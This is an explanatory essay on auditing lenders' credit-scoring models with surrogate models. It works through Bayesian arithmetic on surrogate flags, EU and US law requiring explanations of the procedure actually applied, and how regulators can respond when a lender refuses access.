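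### Why a clean result proves so little

Suppose the regulator's stand-in gives the area default rate no importance at all, and she is tempted to clear the lender. In the earlier example with two area features, correlated at 0.95, and the applicant's own debts, she could have trained either of these models:

| Model | Weight on area default rate | Weight on area unemployment | Weight on debts | Error above the best model |
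|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 0 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Lender's model | 0.975 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.4% |

The two models are equally accurate and their predictions correlate at 0.96, but the lender's model relies heavily on the feature that the stand-in ignores. An auditor who explained only the stand-in could wrongly conclude that the lender's model ignores the feature too. Some training methods, such as the Lasso, make this mistake likely, because zero importance may only mean that the stand-in used a correlated feature instead.

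An explanation of a stand-in model can wrongly suggest that the lender's model uses postcode, because the two models may rely on different features. If the suggestion is right, the auditor can confirm it with one pair of applicants who differ only in postcode and get different results from the lender's model. Confirming that the lender's model doesn't use postcode is harder, because she has to rule out an effect on every kind of applicant, including small groups that her tests may have missed. Even a model that doesn't use postcode could still discriminate by area through proxies.

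An independent stand-in also cannot learn prejudice in the lender's scores that is unrelated to repayment, because it is trained only on who defaulted. A surrogate trained on those scores could learn it.

The zero importance does show that a model can leave out the area default rate and lose little accuracy, which is useful if the lender claims it needs that feature.

### What a flag is worth

A stand-in's explanation can still change how likely it is that the target relies on a feature. The following figures are invented. Before training a stand-in, the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a lender's model relies on postcode. Her stand-ins flag postcode in 80% of cases where the lender's model relies on it and in 40% of cases where it doesn't. Among 1,000 lenders, she would expect:

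| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on postcode | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Model does not | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Of the 520 lenders with a flag, 240 have a model that relies on postcode, so a flag raises the probability from 30% to about 46%. Without a flag, it falls to 60/480, or 12.5%. The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{relies} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{does not} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.80}{0.40} = \frac{6}{7}$$

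If her staff have time to examine 100 lenders, they would find about 46 that rely on postcode if they chose from the flagged group, compared with 30 if they chose at random. That is a worthwhile gain for a test that takes little effort. But if she accused every flagged lender, she would be wrong about more than half of them, and if she cleared all the others, she would miss a fifth of the models that rely on postcode.

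How much a flag tells the regulator depends on how much more often her stand-in flags postcode when the lender's model uses it than when it doesn't. If postcode is a strong predictor of default, the stand-in will probably flag it in either case. With flag rates of 95% when the lender's model uses postcode and 85% when it doesn't, a flag would raise the probability that the model uses it only from 30% to 32%. The regulator can estimate these rates by trying her stand-ins on lenders whose models she has already tested. She can't derive them from published rank correlations, which average over all features and don't separate models that use a given feature from models that don't.

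Training more stand-ins on the same records provides limited extra evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If two stand-ins made their mistakes independently, flags from both would raise the probability to 63%, but a second flag from a near-copy of the first model adds almost nothing.

Paired queries to the target are much stronger evidence. Suppose they detect reliance 95% of the time when it exists, and the target always gives the same output for the same input, so they never report reliance when there is none. A positive result then raises the probability of reliance from 30% to 100%, and a negative result lowers it to about 2%.

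### A credit score that did not match its explanation

Investigators can act on probabilities, but a refused applicant may have a legal right to the reasons for the decision. The leading case in the European Union is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

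CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court held that such information means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one described to CK, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the actual one.

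The word "actually" seems to rule out explaining an independent model in place of the one used. Even if the independent model gave CK the same score, its explanation would describe a procedure that nobody had applied to her. The Austrian court that referred the case worried that companies could otherwise give people incorrect information without their being able to find out.

The judgment leaves room for simplification. The Court said that sending someone a complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the earlier points example with a pass mark of 600, the lender could tell the applicant who scored 570 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. A lender could use a surrogate to search for such changes, provided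 that it checked the answer on the real model to make sure the statement was true of that model.

Trade secrecy doesn't remove the duty. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority that had the postcode finding would therefore have a legal way to examine the lender's model, and little justification for relying only on a stand-in model.

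This ruling is in force, but it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If a lender's employee makes a real decision after seeing the score, the applicant may need to rely on another right.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act might fill that gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". They can do so if the organisation based the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

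It is unclear whether anyone can use this right against a lender in December 2026. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed parts of it. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that these include the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter and is not among the postponed parts, so it arguably applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) treats credit scoring as high-risk only from December 2027. The later date is the safer assumption until a court or the Commission settles the point.

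Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. Under Article 18(8) of that directive, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment uses automated processing of personal data can ask for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. As adopted, the directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so this right may matter sooner than Article 86.

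Neither provision contains the word "actually", and "main elements" suggests that a simplified account could be enough. But each refers to the assessment or decision that the person received, so an explanation of an unrelated model would not address it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, says that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who received an explanation of another model might waste effort contesting a factor that the lender's model never used. A surrogate the lender had checked against its own model, for applicants like her, would be more likely to meet the requirement.

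### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law is more explicit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons may include only factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any of the main reasons.

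The commentary also covers a case similar to the stand-in problem. Lenders often buy a general credit score and use it as one input to their own decision. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose the key factors behind that score. The commentary says these factors do not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. They explain how the score was calculated, not how the lender reached its decision.

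The rule is equally strict about the parts of a single system. If an applicant passes a lender's automatic scoring but an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment, even if the automatic score used the same factors. A lender also cannot simply tick the nearest reason on a standard form. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

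Regulation B allows much more choice of explanation method. Its commentary accepts two methods of choosing reasons, and any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The two methods compare the points an applicant received for each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The comparison with all applicants is the same calculation as SHAP for a linear model.

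The two methods can give different reasons. The applicant from earlier scored 570, with an income of £30,000 and an area default rate of 9%. In this example, the pass mark is 600. Applicants who only just pass earn £45,000 on average and also have an area default rate of 9%.

| Comparison group | Income | Postcode | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (£40,000, 4%) | −20 | −50 | Postcode |
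| Applicants who just passed (£45,000, 9%) | −30 | 0 | Income |

Both answers appear acceptable under the commentary, and both describe the lender's own model. The regulation allows explanation methods to disagree, but this allowance doesn't cover disagreement between models.

A lender might cite the clause about substantially similar results to justify using a stand-in model. It would have to show that the stand-in gives much the same reasons as an accepted method applied to the real model. To show this for every refused applicant, it would have to calculate the real model's reasons, which it could then send instead.

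Suppose a lender used GPT-4o to read applications and Qwen to write the letters explaining refusals. Each letter would have to be accurate, so checking a sample would not be enough. In the earlier tests, Qwen's most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time on the most favourable third of questions. At that rate, nearly one letter in five would give a different main reason from GPT-4o's. The match was worse for "false" answers, which are closer to refusals.

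Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, also conclude that both the text and the purpose of the US rules require the stated reasons to reflect the basis of the model's decision. How to test whether they do remains open. A lender that refuses anyone who has a low income or lives in a certain district can illustrate two of the criteria the paper examines. One applicant meets both conditions, and her refusal letter mentions only income.

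To meet the sufficiency criterion, the stated reason must be enough to produce the decision. Her income meets it, because the model would refuse her for her income even if she lived elsewhere. Comprehensiveness requires that the decision depend on the stated reason. Her income fails this test, because she would still be refused for her district if she earned more. A letter that cites only her income can therefore pass the sufficiency test and leave out the reason an auditor cares about most. The commentary's ban on leaving out a principal reason suggests that both tests should be required. Either test requires running the lender's model, so a lender can't use a stand-in to show that its letters are accurate.

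These requirements remain in force in December 2026. The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on how the duty applies to complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the regulation or the commentary, which make no exception for models that are hard to explain.

A change in US lending rules also affects which findings are most useful to an auditor. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that the CFPB has amended Regulation B on the basis that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, which allege that a neutral practice is unlawful because it harms one group more than another. The amendment took effect in July 2026. Under this Act, evidence that a lender's scores are lower in certain areas now counts for less, and evidence about what the model uses and why the lender included it counts for more. A stand-in model is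 better at showing where scores are lower than at showing what the lender's model uses or why.

### When the lender refuses access

Everyone who has these duties can run the real model. Even a lender that rents a closed model can submit altered applications and observe the results, so it has little need for a stand-in. The case for stand-ins is strongest for outsiders who cannot demand access, such as journalists, researchers and consumer groups, and for regulators who must justify a demand before making it.

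If outsiders could never use stand-in models, a lender could avoid scrutiny by refusing to cooperate. A flag that raises the probability that the lender's model relies on postcode from 30% to 46% is a reasonable ground for asking questions. It also allows the auditor to request something narrower than the whole model, such as having the lender rescore 299 randomly chosen pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. The lender could do this without revealing its weights or training data, though the auditor would need some assurance that it had used the real model.

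A lender's refusal to run such a test might be evidence that its model relies on postcode, but only if lenders whose models don't rely on it usually agree. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of lenders whose models rely on postcode would refuse, compared with 10% of the others. A refusal after a flag would then raise the probability that the model relies on postcode from 46% to 86%. If all lenders refused such requests, the probability would stay at 46%.

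If the regulator has explained only a stand-in for the lender's model, she could write: "Postcode helps to predict default in comparable loan records, and an accurate model can rely on it. We have asked the lender to test whether its model does." She could not yet write that the lender penalises people for where they live, and a refused applicant could not assume that the explanation of the stand-in applies to her own refusal.
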